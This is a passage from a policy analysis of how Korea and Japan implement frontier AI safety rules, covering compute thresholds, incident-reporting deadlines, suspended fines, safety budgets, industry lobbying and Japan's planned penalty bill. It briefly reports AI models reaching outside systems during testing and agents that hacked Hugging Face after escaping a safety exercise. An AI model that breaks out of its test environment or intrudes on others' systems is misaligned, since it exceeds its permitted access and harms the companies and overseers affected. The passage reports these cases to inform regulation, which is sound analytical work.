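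By August 2026 the draft had much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. A company would have 24 hours from learning of an incident to report it, then seven days from that report to describe its initial response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat. BSA compares these deadlines with California's law, and the table adds New York's.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report of a serious incident |
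|---|---|
| Korea, September 2025 draft | 7 days |
| Korea, August 2026 draft | 24 hours |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

If MSIT adopts the 24-hour deadline, Korea will have one of the strictest reporting rules for frontier AI. But the notice was still a draft in late August 2026, and BSA was asking the ministry to delay it until a review of the act had finished. Supporters of delegation can cite the shorter deadline as a response to new risks, though critics can reply that nobody has to meet it yet.

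BSA reasonably complains that the draft defines an incident too broadly. The definition includes a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights that has actually occurred. Korea's constitution protects many basic rights, including privacy and property, so a company might have to report fairly minor errors, and officials could miss the serious reports among them. BSA also worries that companies will assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. That seems less convincing, because an incident under the draft depends on what happened to people, whether or not the company had listed the risk beforehand.

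The draft has a more serious problem when two companies share a model's training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, taking the total over the threshold. If the other conditions are met, the second company takes on all the Article 32 duties, including assessing risks from training it did not do and has no records of. The first company has no duties. BSA suggests making the second company responsible only for risks created by its own changes. That would be fairer to the second company, but nobody would have to assess the risks from the original training, which made up more than four fifths of the total. MSIT could fill this gap by requiring the first company to share its test results, if the act allows it to put duties on a developer below the threshold.

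The review that BSA wants MSIT to wait for began in March 2026, when the ministry set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civic groups. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether training computation is still the right measure and whether the duties should apply to models or to finished systems. The ministry deserves some credit for reopening these questions within two months of the act taking effect, since Article 32 does not require it to. But the review also gives the ministry a convenient reason to leave everything else in draft.

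### A year without fines

In December 2025 MSIT turned down requests to suspend the act's duties but agreed to suspend its fines, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The ministry kept the decree largely as drafted. The duties have therefore been binding since January 2026. The fines are suspended for at least a year, but the ministry can still investigate companies during that time.

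The government gave up less than it might seem, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won and DIGITIMES lists on-site inspections and suspension orders among the ministry's other powers. For a company with annual AI sales in Korea of 10 billion won, the maximum fine is 0.3% of those sales. A suspension order would cost the company about 27 million won in lost sales each day, so it would lose as much as the maximum fine in just over a day.

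Suspension and corrective orders therefore matter more than fines, and MSIT kept the power to issue them. It is not publicly known to have issued one under Article 32, and it has not published how many developers, if any, have sent it their risk assessment results. While the notice remained a draft, developers who wanted to comply would have had only the non-binding guidelines to work from.

The government's draft decree also allowed MSIT to skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if it judged that a complaint was for private gain or meant to obstruct officials, The Asia Business Daily reports. These are ordinary safeguards against wasted effort, but they give a reluctant ministry more reasons not to investigate. Another part of the draft should make enforcement easier. It required foreign companies with annual sales above 1 trillion won, or AI service sales above 10 billion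 won, to appoint a representative in Korea to whom MSIT could send orders. This matters for Article 32 because most of the likely targets are foreign.

### How the government responded to the models of 2026

In 2026 the government amended its decree to carry out changes that parliament had made to promote AI, but left the frontier threshold where it was. The amendments widened the official category of people who have difficulty using AI to include jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. They also set up a way to confirm which AI products public bodies should consider first when buying, as Shin & Kim explain. MSIT gave notice of the amendments on 21 May and they were due to take effect two months later, so the decree procedure was quick enough to respond to new models within months.

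In August the government adopted a set of national AI ethics principles, which Article 27 of the act provides for (정, 2026, *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정*). According to a summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, it wrote them partly because developers had disclosed that models reached outside systems during testing. Officials therefore knew about the kind of incident that Article 32 is meant to address, but they responded with principles that are not legally binding. The principles will guide later rules for particular fields.

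Members of the National Assembly were more active. The nine amendments that they proposed over the summer pull in different directions, as 안 describes.

| Lead sponsor | Main proposal | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Companies must set AI agents' permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems | Tighter |
| Kim Sung-won | The state can designate and manage high-risk models | Tighter |
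| Chae Hyun-il | Public bodies must review security before using AI | Tighter, for public bodies |
| Jeon Jong-deok | AI that assigns or manages workers counts as high-impact | Tighter |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Developers can train on data that is not personal | Looser |
| Kim Woo-young | Simple edits made with AI need no label | Looser |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Developers and service providers have separate labelling duties | Unclear |

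Kim Sung-won's bill is the most important for frontier models. Its sponsors argue that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models. Article 32 is such a system on paper, but ten legislators either overlooked it or thought it inadequate, which suggests that it had made little visible difference in its first six months. They needed a bill because Article 32 depends on training computation and does not let the government designate models by decree. Jeon's proposal, by contrast, would tighten a rule that officials could have tightened themselves, since the act already lets the government add fields to the high-impact list by decree, as CSET's translation shows.

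As of 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the science and ICT committee and two were still open for public comment. The bills do not show that parliament would have regulated frontier AI more strictly than MSIT, because proposing a bill is easy. The Assembly's changes to the act so far suggest that it would not have. KLRI's list of the act's contents includes three articles inserted since the act passed, and they concern help with the cost of using AI and the creation of research institutes.

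The question became more urgent in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and declared that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun. The heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Korea was trying to catch up with the United States and China, and 전자신문's *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI* (2026) argued for "safe acceleration", in which the country would improve its models and safety technology together.

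Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister responsible for the act, took a similar line on 16 September. In remarks reported in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026), Bae wrote that a leading country that slows down is in a completely different position from one that is still catching up, and that Korea could not afford to slow down. Bae also wanted brakes that worked properly, so the objection was to slowing AI development, not to regulating it.

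But Bae's argument does not explain why the frontier rules stayed the same. The ministry said in 2025 that no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so stricter incident reporting under Article 32 would have fallen mainly on American companies and would not have slowed Korean developers. The government could also have lowered the threshold somewhat without covering any Korean models.

Ha Jung-woo, who became the standing vice chair of the president's AI strategy council in August, wants Korea to be able to make its own frontier models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha pointed to the American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June as a warning that foreign models could become unavailable. If the policy succeeds, Korean models will approach the threshold for regulation, and a ministry that paid for their development will have to decide whether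 to regulate them. The government would find it easier to set a strict rule now, while most of the companies affected are foreign.

이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도* (2026) reports that at the end of September MSIT announced a working group of officials and private experts to draft a national master plan for AI safety. The plan could lead to binding rules, but the ministry did not use any of its powers over developers by setting up the group.

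### What the government is spending

A week later, the legislator Lee Ju-hee published a breakdown of the ministry's proposed budget for 2027. MSIT planned to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, such as model development, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) on safety and trust, as 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. Safety spending would grow by 36% in 2027 and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116%, which implies a ratio of about 141 to 1 in 2026.

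The comparison may make the ministry's priorities look more lopsided than they are, because buying chips costs far more than writing rules. A single project to buy computing servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won, more than half the infrastructure total, and nobody would expect a safety budget to match it. A ministry could also lower its compute threshold without spending much.

The size of the safety budget is more worrying than the ratio. The 27.4 billion won has to cover safety testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), measures against deepfakes, and work on ethics and impact assessments, so only part of it can go to frontier models. The decree's risk condition requires somebody to judge whether a model could cause broad and serious harm. Korea's AI Safety Institute is building a national system for such evaluations, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026).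 If the institute cannot afford to test the leading models thoroughly, MSIT will have to rely on what their developers tell it, or assume that the condition isn't met.

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, told ZDNet Korea in November that the country needed a safety system whose effects people could feel, and a place for them to take their new worries about AI. This goal is broader than checking a few frontier developers, and the two would compete for the same money.

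### The November principles

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, the council on which Ha is vice chair, adopted principles for future AI legislation. Legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or the rules made under them before proposing new laws. It puts clarifying current standards for companies ahead of adding duties. If AI misuse creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle, the government is to legislate quickly. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026) sets out the principles.

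The preference for amending existing rules should please supporters of delegation, because it directs ministries to their quickest tools. The preference for clarification limits what ministries would use those tools for. It is unclear how the principles apply to the compute threshold. Lowering it to 10^25 FLOP would create no new type of duty but would impose existing duties on more companies, so a ministry could defend either lowering the threshold or leaving it unchanged as consistent with the principles.

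The rule on urgent legislation also seems badly suited to frontier AI. It applies once a danger has become real, whereas Article 32 is meant to make developers look for dangers before anyone gets hurt. Waiting for evidence is a poor policy for a model that could cause a disaster the first time somebody misuses it, especially if the government then needs months to pass a law. It is sensible only when a product's harms are small and the government can correct them.

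The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to identify ten ways to strengthen the national AI action plan. The committee is therefore planning for extreme capabilities, but none of this changed what frontier developers had to do in 2026.

### Whether a year of guidance is a good defence

MSIT argues in its defence that a new law works better if companies first learn how to follow it. The Asia Business Daily reports that an official described the act as "not a regulation intended to punish, but a guide" to help the industry adapt, and that the ministry promised advice and financial support for small firms. This is a good argument for most of the companies that the act covers. Nearly half the start-ups in the 2025 survey did not know the act's details, and written guidance could teach them almost as much as fines in January would have.

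The argument is much weaker for frontier developers. They have large legal departments, and California already requires the biggest American ones to publish safety frameworks. They do not need a year of free advice to learn how to assess risks. At most 132 of the enquiries that the ministry's support desk had received by late September, well under a third, could have been about Article 32.

A better defence is that MSIT did not yet know what to require. Its study group was reconsidering the computation measure, the incident deadlines had changed a great deal between drafts, and a badly written rule could have sent officials thousands of useless reports. But an interim notice limited to incidents involving deaths, serious injuries or major damage would have avoided most of that problem, and the ministry could have widened it later.

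So far, the Korean record supports the critics' worry about inaction more than their worry about deliberate weakening. The government narrowed the frontier provision when it wrote the decree and has not changed the threshold since. Its one significant move towards stricter rules, the 24-hour deadline, was still a draft when BSA commented on it. But the record covers less than a year, and the delay could still prove worthwhile if the ministry finishes its notice and starts enforcing it in 2027.

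MSIT has issued no known orders under Article 32, which could mean that every developer has complied, that no model meets the three conditions, or that nobody is checking. It could show which is true by publishing which leading models it has checked against the conditions, how many sets of results developers have submitted and how many orders it has issued. If developers of covered models submitted thorough assessments without an order, the year of guidance worked. If they submitted nothing and MSIT took no action, critics of delegation are right about Korea. If MSIT checked the models that caused alarm in September and found that none of them qualified, its conditions are too narrow, and it could widen them with a new decree in about two months.

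## Japan: why a law without binding powers is going back to parliament

Japan's government had no binding powers over frontier developers, unlike Korea's, which has such powers but has barely used them. Japan's AI Promotion Act put no safety duties on developers, so when ministers decided in autumn 2026 that they wanted some, they had to start preparing a bill for the Diet.

### What the act lets the government do

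Article 16 is the government's main tool. It lets officials collect information on how people develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which improper development or use infringed people's rights or interests. Officials can then give businesses guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures", according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Neither Article 16 nor the duty to cooperate in Article 7 carries a penalty, so officials can ask a developer for its safety tests but cannot make it hand them over. Officials could not rely on the phrase "other necessary measures" to impose a fine or a binding order, which would need a clearer basis in statute.

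The government chose this arrangement deliberately. In December 2024 an expert panel recommended a law that would let the state ask Japanese and foreign businesses for information. The panel wanted regulation only where the state could not expect businesses to act voluntarily, as Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). In January 2025 Jiji Press reported that the government had left penalties out of its bill and planned to publish the names of AI businesses involved in human rights violations and similar abuses.

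Supplementary Article 2 requires the government to review how the act is working as international trends and social and economic conditions change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The article sets no date for the review and gives the government no power to add duties itself.

### What guidelines could adapt

Without a new statute, the government could only revise its guidelines. The communications and economy ministries first published their AI guidelines for business in April 2024, before the act existed. They issued new versions in November 2024, March 2025 and March 2026, and plan another for late March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026).

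The March 2026 version defined AI agents for the first time. It warned that they might act in unintended ways, and recommended human checks and minimal permissions. The ministries' staff later described this advice as basic and poorly organised. In October they proposed dividing the work among developers, providers and users, a change that, like the March version, needs no vote in the Diet. Developers would build in a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent when it behaves abnormally, providers would monitor the whole service, and users would prepare procedures for shutting it down.

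Guidelines can also cover new subjects and foreign companies. In August 2026 the government released principles urging AI companies to disclose how they collect training data. The principles cover overseas operators that serve Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). But Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* notes that they are not binding, so a company can legally keep its methods secret.

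The business guidelines have not changed very quickly either. Officials could publish a new version at any time but have settled into a yearly cycle of expert meetings and consultation. By comparison, Korea's science ministry scheduled only two months to amend a binding decree. A rule's legal form limits how fast officials can change it, but much of the delay comes from how they choose to work.

In a survey in late 2025, 81% of companies knew of the business guidelines and 46% used them, up from 79% and 40% a year earlier, 日本時事新聞 reports. The companies belonged to five industry bodies, including the Japan Deep Learning Association, so they were probably more interested in AI than most. That is decent progress for advice aimed at thousands of ordinary firms. But the figures are a poor measure of frontier risk, because one developer that ignores the advice could cause a disaster however many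 others follow it.

The act added a second guideline, under Article 13, which the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted in December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers. It too relies on voluntary effort. In its *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, the Cabinet Office expected the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's technical body for AI safety, to use the guidelines as a basis for evaluating models. AISI can test a model already on sale without asking its developer, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or examine its safety records.

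### The companies that did not cooperate

Some businesses did not cooperate when the government carried out an investigation under Article 16. A Cabinet Office working group recorded this in a draft outline dated 18 November 2026, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026).

The group did not name the businesses, say how many others had cooperated, or describe what the government was investigating. The investigation may have had nothing to do with frontier safety. But a duty to cooperate is most useful when a company does not want to, and in those cases Article 7 did not work. It is also odd that the group withheld the names, since the government's plan in January 2025 was to use publicity as the sanction instead of penalties.

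Members had raised other problems at the group's first meeting, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of the minutes. One thought that Article 16 worked in some areas and not in others, and that the time might have come to make some disclosures compulsory. Another pointed out that the article presupposes an actual infringement of rights, and asked whether officials could demand reports when harm was only likely. If a developer's own tests showed that its model could break into a power company's control systems, nobody would have lost any rights yet, so the analysis of past infringements that Article 16 provides for would not fit the case. This makes the law badly designed for this kind of risk.

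Members also noted that industry-specific laws mostly regulate how people use AI. None covered the stages in which a company develops and experiments with a model.

### A month from first meeting to bill outline

The revision then moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | The working group's first meeting | Members discuss the limits of Article 16 |
| 11 November | Second meeting, with a hearing of AI companies | Officials propose a safety duty, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties |
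| 18 November | Draft outline, which members consider without meeting in person | Adds reports on demand and a larger role for AISI, and limits when penalties apply |
| 27 November | Outline of a bill | The government plans to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet |

Prime Minister Takaichi announced the review to an international audience on 9 November, at a conference on AI security hosted by France. Two days later the news agency Kyodo reported that the government would publish a full reform plan by the end of the year, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes the bill outline of 27 November. The government intends to submit the bill in the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in January, according to Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026).

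The group could work this fast partly because it kept the subject narrow. Officials proposed binding law only where an AI system above a certain level of performance poses one of a few specified risks, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. The specified risks are misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society.

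The group also kept the aims of the 2025 act. In its draft outline, it calls regulating the development and use of AI in themselves inappropriate and sees no need to change the national policy of promoting both. This probably made the revision easier for ministries and companies to accept.

### What providers would have to do

The revision would place new duties on companies that provide high-performance AI as a service. They would need safeguards such as making a system refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and stopping it from breaking into other companies' servers, according to Kyodo, as cited in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). Providers would also have to report serious harm, and officials could demand further information. People who only use AI would face no penalties.

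If officials thought a provider's safeguards were inadequate, they would first recommend improvements. If the provider ignored the recommendation, they could issue an order, and the provider would be penalised only if it defied that order. The draft outline calls such penalties "indirect" because they punish a company for defying the government, not for how it develops or uses AI.

| Situation | Act as it stands | Proposed revision |
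|---|---|---|
| A provider refuses to give officials information | Officials can advise it or publicise the matter | Penalty |
| Officials think its safeguards are weak | Guidance | Recommendation, then an order, then a penalty |
| Its AI causes serious harm | No duty to report | Duty to report |
| Its tests reveal a danger but nobody has been hurt | No duty to report | Must answer if officials ask |
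| It neglects safety but obeys once ordered | No penalty | No penalty |

The first row deals directly with the companies that refused to cooperate. The fourth improves on Article 16 because the working group wants officials to gather information when serious harm is likely, as well as after it happens. But under the draft, providers must report harm without being asked only after it has occurred. A company could find a serious danger in its own tests and not report it, and officials would have to suspect a problem before they knew what to ask. A duty to report dangerous test results would close this gap with little extra burden.

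The last row shows the biggest weakness. A provider could skip its safety work, cause a serious accident, report it on time, obey the resulting order and pay nothing under this law. That gives providers much less reason to prevent irreversible accidents, although the leniency is reasonable for fixable faults and spares honest companies from punishment for misjudging a new technology. Some members had suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties for cases that threaten public safety, but the draft outline ruled out direct penalties.

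The penalties may also be small. The outline of 18 November gave no amounts, but Faisal reports that a business could face a fine of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and an individual up to a year in prison. Officials could also inspect premises and name offenders, according to the same report. The maximum fine would be roughly thirty times Korea's, but a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would take in that much in about half an hour. The threat of prison, an inspection or bad publicity would therefore probably matter more to it.

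Most of the likely targets are foreign. The draft covers any foreign service with a certain level of use in Japan, and Jiji Press thinks the government has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Inspectors can visit an office in Tokyo, but the records and engineers may be in California. Members of the working group worried that if Japan could not enforce the law abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies. The law's effect on foreign developers will depend largely on whether an order can make them withdraw a model from Japan, since access to the Japanese market is the main thing they stand to lose.

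### Where the capability line goes, and who draws it

The working group has not decided how capable a system must be for the duties to apply. It looked at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 used by California and other American states. At the first meeting, a member argued that the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall over time and that the law should also classify models by measuring what they can do. Kyodo reported on 29 November that the detailed criteria would come later.

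Who sets the criteria may matter more than the initial figure. If the act left the figure to a cabinet order, which the cabinet can adopt without a vote in the Diet, Japan's arrangement would be much like Korea's, with a similar risk that ministers never revise the figure. Faisal describes something closer to case-by-case designation, in which the government would name "specified service providers" based on their number of users and the performance of their products, which AISI would assess.

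Designation would let Japan cover a dangerous model that needed little computation to train, but developers would be less sure before training whether the law would cover them. The working group wants clear criteria so that companies can tell whether the law applies to them. The Diet could help by requiring the government to publish the tests for designation in advance and review them every year.

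The test of use in Japan could leave out some important systems. A developer might keep its strongest model for its own staff, so the model would have no Japanese users. If an agent running on that model broke into a Japanese hospital's network, the duties might not apply even if the company also sold a popular chatbot in Japan. This case is realistic because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped during a safety exercise. A bill meant to stop AI from breaking into other companies' servers should therefore cover a provider's internal testing as well as its public service.

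Models with openly published weights are another difficulty, because anyone can run a copy and the original developer may be unknown. Members raised this problem in October. The draft outline would generally rely on the upstream provider to ensure safety, and is cautious about putting the same duties on a company that builds someone else's AI into its product. This approach depends on Japanese officials being able to find the upstream provider.

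### Did Japan lose a year?

Critics of the 2025 act can argue that Japan wasted time on a law that could not work. The government had plenty of warning. In February 2024, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) for the ruling party's AI project team, asking whether frontier models needed legal regulation. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai are now on the working group. That May, the government's AI strategy team produced *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which had sections on when to use binding law and on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI.

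Eighteen months passed between the act's enactment and the outline of the bill. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it fell about fifteenfold in that time. Developers in Japan still have no binding duties for frontier AI.

Defenders can reply that the government always meant to proceed in stages. According to the AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), the panel behind the act wanted officials to begin with guidelines, investigations and advice, and then keep studying the legal system to deal with future risks. On this view, the act gave Japan a headquarters led by the prime minister, an expert panel that could set up a working group at short notice, and experience of what voluntary investigation could achieve. It also gave companies time to get used to dealing with the state. By November 2026, at least one leading developer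 had told the working group that it supported binding rules for frontier models, although another had warned against a rigid approach.

The institutions seem to have helped with drafting, but the political agreement is harder to credit to the act. The working group justified binding rules by citing the growing danger of AI cyberattacks and unexpected behaviour in 2026, and the laws already in force in Europe and California. Those reasons would have applied without the act. Australia, which had no AI framework statute, also decided on binding frontier rules in November 2026 and expects a bill in early 2027, at about the same time as Japan.

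A tougher law in 2025 might not have made Japan much safer. Korea's binding duties took effect in January 2026, but no orders under them were publicly known by the end of the year. A Japanese bill drafted in early 2025 might also have barely covered agents breaking into servers, which the guidelines did not address in detail until 2026.

The most convincing criticism is the narrower one that the government asked businesses for information without any penalty for refusing, even though the panel had recognised in December 2024 that the state needed it, including from foreign businesses. A fine for withholding information or lying to officials would have given Japan better evidence for the law it is now writing, without stopping anybody from developing AI or setting a capability threshold too early. The government could have kept the rest of its rules voluntary.

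### What the Diet's timetable would show

The 2025 act moved quickly through the Diet. The government aimed to submit it that February, the Diet enacted it on 28 May, and it was fully in force by 1 September. If the revision follows the same calendar, its duties will begin around September 2027, ten months after the working group first met. That would be slower than amending a Korean decree, but fast for a new set of legal duties backed by penalties.

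Passage on that schedule would support the defenders' claim that a soft law can prepare the way for a binding one. It would also weaken the general case for delegation, which depends on parliaments being slow, because the Diet would have imposed a new burden on powerful companies within a single session. A long delay would suggest that the 2025 act won little consent, and would increase the critics' estimate of the time lost.

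The date the duties begin will be more informative than the date of the vote. The Diet could pass the bill in May but leave the capability threshold to a later cabinet order, and providers would have no duties until that order was issued. Britain's power to regulate chatbots shows how easily this can happen when ministers have no deadline. To avoid it, the Diet could put a provisional threshold in the act itself, such as 10^25 FLOP, and let the government replace it once AISI has a better test.

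## Who shapes the implementing rules in Korea and Japan

Officials usually write a decree or cabinet order after most legislators have turned to other work, and the companies it will cover help with the details. Critics of delegation suspect that firms use this stage to win concessions they could not get in the statute. That claim is easier to check in Korea than in most countries because Korea published successive drafts of its AI decree. In Japan, six AI companies have already given their views on a bill that has not yet reached the Diet.

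A request from industry followed by a lighter rule is weak evidence of influence. Suppose ten points in a decree are in dispute, firms want the lighter option on all ten, and the ministry already prefers it on eight. The final text will match the firms' requests on those eight points even if officials ignore the requests. To show influence, a critic has to establish who took part, what they asked for, what changed between drafts, and whether the ministry had another reason for the change. The most convincing evidence would be a ministry giving up its stated position after firms object to a point that nobody else had raised.

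### Korea's drafts

MSIT missed its deadline of June 2025 and released a first draft of the decree, with 34 provisions, on 8 September, according to Lee. Nine days later it added draft notices and guidelines and invited comments on all the drafts. Formal consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December, and the President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

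The formal consultation seems to have changed little. The software association BSA filed eleven pages of comments on the last day (BSA, 2025). Yoo reports that two days later, MSIT announced it would finalise the decree without major amendments. Two days was too short to rewrite the decree in response to the comments, although officials may already have considered most of the arguments, since they had been collecting opinions since September and BSA had written to them in October.

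More changed between the September and November drafts, and the clearest change went against the industry. The September draft let companies label AI-generated output in a form that either people or machines could read. The November draft still allowed machine-readable labels, but required companies using them to tell people at least once that generative AI had made the output. BSA asked MSIT to restore the September wording, apparently without success. The later draft of the safety notice also set a much shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents.

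The industry's biggest gain, the suspension of fines, came before the formal comments, so they cannot explain it. The Ministry of Science and ICT's September draft already included a period of guidance before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The minister had already reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation in April 2025, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (2025). In its November press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry described its approach as promoting AI rather than regulating it.

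The simplest explanation is that the ministry wanted light rules from the start. Firms may have privately encouraged that preference before September. The ministry said it had gathered opinions from industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, but did not say in the press release what each had wanted.

### What each group asked for

CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, submitted the most extensive foreign comments on the September draft. The table compares its main requests with those of other groups.

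| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the duties | BSA | Refused |
| Delay enforcement or fines | CCIA, ITIF | Fines suspended for at least a year; orders and inspections still possible |
| Stop using training computation as the test | CCIA, BSA, ITIF | Refused |
| Put the technology and risk conditions in the decree, not in a lower rule | CCIA | Apparently met |
| Leave out fine-tuned models | CCIA | Not met; the 2026 draft notice counts fine-tuning |
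| Review the compute threshold periodically | CCIA | No duty to review, though MSIT set up a study group in March 2026 |
| Explain unclear standards | Start-ups, in a survey | Support desk and long guidelines, but still many questions |
| Strengthen protection of human rights | Human rights commission, civil society groups | Largely refused |

MSIT was less tough on firms than its refusals suggest. The National Assembly wrote the duties, their starting date and the computation test into the act, so the ministry probably had no power to suspend the duties or abandon the test by decree. It could decide how to enforce fines, and on that it gave firms most of what they wanted. This lends some support to the critics' claim, since firms did better where the ministry had discretion. The outcome also shows that a statutory duty can survive lobbying at the decree stage, even if the penalty for breaching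 it does not.

MSIT said suspending fines had practically the same effect as suspending the regulation, according to a policy paper that BSA quotes. BSA disagreed because officials kept their other powers. By October 2026, Amazon Web Services, a BSA member, was happier with the result. It praised Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

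CCIA's success on the two extra conditions is harder to judge. The September package put them in the draft notice. Moving them into the decree makes the law clearer, as CCIA wanted, without exempting any more models. But a minister who later finds the conditions too narrow can no longer remove them acting alone.

Frontier developers had less reason to object than the length of these submissions suggests. CCIA called the safety duties "not onerous" and in line with what companies already did voluntarily, but objected to which systems they applied to. It also asked for regular reviews of the compute threshold, which many safety advocates want too, but the government did not grant this request.

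Civil society groups gained the least from commenting. Korea's human rights commission wanted substantial changes to the draft, and the *Korea CSO Joint Statement* urged the government to accept them. *S. Korea* (Sangeun Lee, 2025), an article in the newspaper Hankyung, reports that critics called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would hurt competitiveness. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of a balanced draft, because each side has an incentive to complain whatever it contains, but a ministry can still present them as proof.

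### American trade pressure

Foreign firms can also ask their own governments to help. The International Trade Administration described the AI Basic Act as an opportunity and a potential regulatory challenge for American companies, and encouraged them to send MSIT their comments. CCIA argued that a compute threshold could breach Korea's commitments under the World Trade Organization and its free trade agreement with the United States. In its view, the threshold would cover American developers but not Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, whose V3 model used much less computation.

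The argument is a stronger reason to change the test than to weaken it. A test based on capability would cover a dangerous Chinese model without exempting an equally dangerous American one. CCIA did ask for such a test, which would have required amending the act.

In November 2025, South Korea and the United States issued a joint fact sheet on trade, promising that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital regulation. It mentioned network fees and online platforms but not frontier AI. Korea's compute threshold was 10^26 FLOP both before and after the fact sheet, so there is no visible concession to attribute to American pressure. Trade pressure might still help explain why Korea has not lowered the threshold since. A lower threshold would mainly affect American developers, and a ministry might want to avoid that argument during a trade dispute. No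 public record confirms this explanation.

### The AI data centre decree

The evidence that firms changed MSIT's position is much stronger for data centres. A special act due to take effect on 10 March 2027 offers AI data centres faster permits and other help, but leaves the criteria for which centres qualify to a decree. *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry has been meeting operators since July 2026.

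Under an early draft, a centre qualified if its AI equipment used at least 10 megawatts (MW). A smaller centre could qualify if its AI equipment used at least 300 kilowatts and accounted for 60% of the power used by all its computing equipment. Operators objected that they could often convert only part of an existing centre to AI. MSIT then moved to cut the figures to 5 MW, 250 kilowatts and 50% (최, 2026, *정부, AIDC 진입 장벽 낮춘다…하위법령 입법예고 앞두고 기준 완화 가닥*). The draft the ministry published on 20 November uses the lower figures.

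For example, a centre that uses 6 MW of its 20 MW of computing equipment for AI would have failed both early tests, because 6 MW is below 10 MW and 30% is below 60%. It passes the new 5 MW test. This comes close to the convincing case of influence described above, because the operators had asked for this kind of change and given a practical reason, and MSIT abandoned its own draft figures.

The November draft gives operators a narrower exemption from power grid assessments than officials were discussing in early September. The exemption under discussion then covered centres of up to 100 MW (최, 2026, *AIDC 가르는 '기술기준' 나왔다*). The draft covers only centres of up to 50 MW outside the capital region, although MSIT also plans a fast track for very large ones.

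Data centre operators want the rule to cover them because it brings benefits, so this case is not evidence that MSIT weakens safety duties whenever companies ask. Lowering the data centre threshold helps operators, whereas lowering the threshold in Article 32 would give developers new duties. If the data centre threshold is too low, the state will help some centres that did not need it and can correct the figure later, but a safety rule that is too weak may cause permanent harm, including to people who have never heard of it. The two kinds of rule overlap a little, since a grid assessment is a safeguard and a wider definition exempts more centres from it.

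ZDNet Korea reports that ministry officials preferred electrical power to computing performance as the measure because AI chips improve so quickly that a handful of machines might soon pass a computation threshold. But the ministry has left the computation threshold for frontier models at its original figure.

Parliament has given people who live near data centres more attention than the ministry has. MSIT plans to publish guidelines on consulting residents in the first half of 2027. After complaints from part of Seoul's Yeongdeungpo district, which has four data centres and expects nine more, ten lawmakers led by Chae Hyun-il proposed requiring large centres to get a local government permit as well. Industry representatives fear another barrier, according to *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진* (최, 2026). Even this bill leaves the definition of "large" to a presidential decree, so operators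 would get another chance to argue about the threshold.

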